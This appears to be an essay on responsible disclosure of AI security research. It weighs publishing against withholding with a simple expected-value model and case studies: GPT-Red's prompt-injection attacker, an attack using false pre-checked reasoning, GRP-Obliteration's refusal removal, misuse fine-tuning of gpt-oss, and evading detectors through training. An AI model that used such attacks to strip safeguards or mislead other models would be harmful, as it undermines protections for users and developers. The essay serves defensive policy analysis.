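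Other misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. The same difficulty applies to models trained to persuade.

Releasing a detector for AI-written text doesn't necessarily prevent misuse. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" (2019), which introduced the fake-news generator Grover, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. An adversary could go further by using a public detector in preference training, rewarding a model for text the detector fails to catch.

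Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They wrote before companies offered chatbots and agents to the public, and a prompt injection against a hosted agent fits the comparison with software vulnerabilities better than most of their examples do. They also leave out benefits other than security, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories.

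### A worked decision

A simple model shows how the chance of rediscovery affects the decision. Let $D$ be the harm that defenders could prevent if they learned of a result, and $H$ the harm that attackers could do with it. Let $d$ and $a$ be the chances that defenders and attackers would have the result anyway. The net value of publishing is

$$V = (1-d)D - (1-a)H.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit to defenders is $D=3$, the harm from attackers is $H=5$, and the chance that defenders get the result without publication is $d=0.2$. If attackers also have a 20% chance of getting it anyway, the net value of publishing is 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1.6. If their chance is 80%, the net value is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = +1.4. Publishing breaks even when their chance is 52%.

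The chance that others will rediscover a result is a reason to publish it only when attackers are more likely than defenders to find it. If both are equally likely to find it, the decision matters less, but the better choice stays the same. For example, suppose publication would do 3 units of good through defenders and 5 units of harm through attackers. If each group has an 80% chance of finding the result anyway, the value of publishing is 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.4, compared with −2 if neither would find it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defenders are often large technology companies, which may be the most likely to find a result themselves.

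Researchers also argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think a laboratory should ignore this when deciding and ask what it would want the whole field to do. The model helps explain why. Another group's paper would reach both attackers and defenders, so it would raise both $a$ and $d$, perhaps to 80%. Each laboratory would then calculate that its own paper causes a loss of only 0.4, but if they all published for this reason, together they would cause the full loss of 1.6.

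This is a good rule for laboratories that can influence each other. It is less convincing for a laboratory that knows a rival will publish next month regardless. By withholding its work, that laboratory can gain a month at most, and it should ask whether defenders could do anything useful in that month.

The model can also include private sharing. Suppose a laboratory tells half of the defenders, which gives half the benefit, and there is a 10% chance that the result leaks to attackers. With $d$ still at 20%, the values are:

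| Chance that attackers get it anyway | Publish | Withhold | Share privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 80% | +1.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

Private sharing does well in both rows, so it suits a laboratory that can't estimate $a$. In the first row, it stops being worthwhile if the chance of a leak exceeds 30%.

### GPT-Red and the university attacker

OpenAI described GPT-Red's general design and results but did not release the model. In its announcement, OpenAI says this keeps GPT-Red's malicious abilities away from adversaries while the company's products still become more robust. According to Yin and colleagues, OpenAI hasn't released the details of the training recipe either.

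OpenAI did publish one new kind of attack, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. The attack gives a model false reasoning and presents it as reasoning the model has already checked. Its success rate reached at least 95% on GPT-5.1 but stayed below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thus largely fixed the flaw in its own newest model before describing it, as is customary in computer security. Its announcement doesn't mention warning other developers, whose models might have had the same weakness.

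About eleven weeks after that announcement, Yin and colleagues published the method and code for their small attacker model. In their ethics statement, they argue that weak tests create a false sense of security and explain that all the experiments took place in simulated environments. The statement doesn't cover the decision to release the code, which needed its own justification. Their attacker worked on models it hadn't trained against, so a fix by one company wouldn't make the code harmless. But the code lets smaller developers test their agents against a much stronger attacker than most could design themselves.

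The short interval suggests that OpenAI's secrecy did little to delay the development of effective prompt-injection attackers in general. Withholding GPT-Red itself may still be worthwhile, because nobody has shown that the university attacker is equally strong. OpenAI's announcement may have created an idea hazard by showing that such training works on frontier models, but the university team was already building on public research and may not have needed that information.

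### GRP-Obliteration

Russinovich and colleagues published the method behind GRP-Obliteration, including the judge's full instructions. They withheld the code to reduce misuse and offered it on request for "legitimate research purposes", but did not say how they would decide which requests qualified.

Withholding the code probably has little effect. The method runs on a public training library, so an experienced engineer could rebuild it from the paper. The restriction mostly stops people who can't do that, and they can already download models that don't refuse requests.

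In the model above, both $D$ and $H$ were fairly small. Attackers had other easy ways to remove refusals, and defenders had known since 2023 that fine-tuning could do it. The paper's most useful finding for defenders was that an attacker no longer needs to supply any harmful answers, which matters to companies that sell reinforcement learning as a service. That was a good reason to publish the finding and the general method. The case for printing the judge's full instructions is weaker, since Microsoft could have shared them on request along with the code.

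### Testing gpt-oss before release

In August 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, which it couldn't take back once they were released. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger model by acting as a skilled adversary with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed the adversary could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

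The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging the model's abilities. Then they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The biology version scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the team's own tests and did worse on the others. Cybersecurity training made little difference, mostly because the model's failures came from general problems such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

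OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" risk, the level at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach that level either. OpenAI released the safety-trained models and an outline of the misuse training, but withheld the misuse-trained versions.

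Six months later, GRP-Obliteration removed most of the refusals from the smaller gpt-oss model. OpenAI's tests had assumed that someone would do this, so the result didn't undermine its decision. Any laboratory that plans to release weights should make the same assumption and evaluate the most harmful model an adversary could make from them.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already available and found that it added little risk. They didn't retrain those models for misuse, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. But small increases from a series of releases can add up to a large one. If ten releases each raised a dangerous ability by 5%, the total increase would be 63%. The team therefore recommends considering the absolute level of risk as well.

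That level has since risen. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. It could set this limit because it controls access to Astra, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all of its abilities.

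### The cryptography findings

Two recent decisions in cryptography, a field outside alignment research, show how the same company can reasonably publish one attack and withhold another. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them in July carried little immediate risk.

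In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But they published the advice defenders most need, which is to move to newer "post-quantum" standards that don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

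A fix therefore exists, but as with the master keys, it will take time to reach everyone. Publishing the methods now would help attackers before most defenders have moved. Secrecy probably won't last forever, because two laboratories have already found weaknesses independently and others may follow. But it only needs to last until the most important systems have moved, so the case for withholding is stronger here than it is for an unfixable attack on open weights.

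Partial disclosure also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Without the details, outsiders couldn't judge for themselves how serious the problem was.

### Open or closed by default?

Researchers developed the case for openness after OpenAI delayed the release of its larger GPT-2 models in 2019. Grover's developers released their code, and later their largest model, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

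Their success showed that skilled people could copy GPT-2, but many potential abusers have less skill. Copying is also much harder when training takes as much compute as GPT-Red's did. The case for openness is stronger for findings and defences, which many people can check and improve.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a forum post, urges alignment researchers to consider the worst malicious use of their ideas before publishing, and to be careful about whom they share them with. It adapts a calculation by Paul Christiano of whether safety research speeds up AI too much. Christiano guessed that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of the field, that they advance AI's abilities a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly, and that a month of faster AI progress does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. Multiplying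 these guesses gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the benefit.

The post applies the same three ratios to single publications but says that hard numbers are "essentially impossible" to find. Its author later endorsed it less strongly and agreed with a criticism by Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher. Nanda argued that newcomers greatly overestimate the harm their work could do, and that this anxiety drives some of them out of the field. A rule against publishing would most burden newcomers, whose first projects are unlikely to be dangerous. The rule makes more sense for a large laboratory that has a working attack and the staff to assess the risk.

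Graded release is a middle course between publishing everything and withholding everything. A laboratory can publish the finding first and release more as defenders apply fixes. This works when a fix is on its way, as with the cryptography findings. If no fix is coming, waiting only postpones the harm, so the laboratory has to decide which parts to withhold indefinitely.

Laboratories can also share results with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI could run GPT-Red against rivals' models and send each company the attacks that worked. The rivals would get useful training data without getting GPT-Red itself. However, large companies would choose whom to trust, and could easily leave out universities and small developers.

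By default, laboratories should probably publish findings and defences, share attack code with people who can use it to fix weaknesses, and keep strong attacker models private. They should depart from this when they have a specific reason, such as a weakness so widespread that even announcing it would be dangerous.

### What secrecy costs

Publishing code lets outsiders check a study's results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found bugs in Wen and colleagues' study of misleading models by reading its code. Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-Red's results this way unless the company gives them access, so OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6's robustness depend largely on its own testing.

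Some claims are easy to verify without full publication. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack code and see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and even with a formal proof, human experts may need to confirm that the proof establishes the right statement. A laboratory that wanted to keep its attack code secret could let outsiders choose a test key and then show that it can break that key. OpenAI could likewise let outside testers write new scenarios for GPT-Red and count its successes. Where even confidential checks are impossible, a laboratory should make more modest claims.

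Secrecy also keeps safety methods from spreading. OpenAI's customers benefit from training against GPT-Red, but people who use another company's agent are protected only if that company develops something similar. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold good training methods, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company is doing so for safety or for profit.

### What conferences and companies require

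NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires authors to follow its code of ethics, which is the basis for part of its submission checklist. For models with a high risk of misuse, it asks authors to include safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before getting access. This gives authors a reason to think about release, but a code of conduct won't deter someone who already intends to cause harm.

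Enforcement by conferences is limited. At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers mainly look at papers that ordinary reviewers have flagged, and only the programme committee can accept or reject a paper (NeurIPS, 2026). By then the researchers may already have posted it online, as Microsoft's did with GRP-Obliteration. Rejection would withhold the conference's endorsement but leave the method public.

OpenAI's review of gpt-oss was more demanding, because it came before the release and included an attempt to misuse the model. But that procedure measures what a model can do, so it doesn't readily apply to a paper on removing refusals from other companies' models, where the danger depends on who reads the paper and what they could already do without it. Laboratories need a similar review for papers and code, done by people who won't get credit for the publication.

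The best time for that review is before the research starts. Bostrom warns that military researchers can arm the enemy, because spies or leaks may pass on what they invent. A laboratory that trains a powerful attacker takes a similar risk, since someone could steal the weights even if the laboratory publishes nothing about them.
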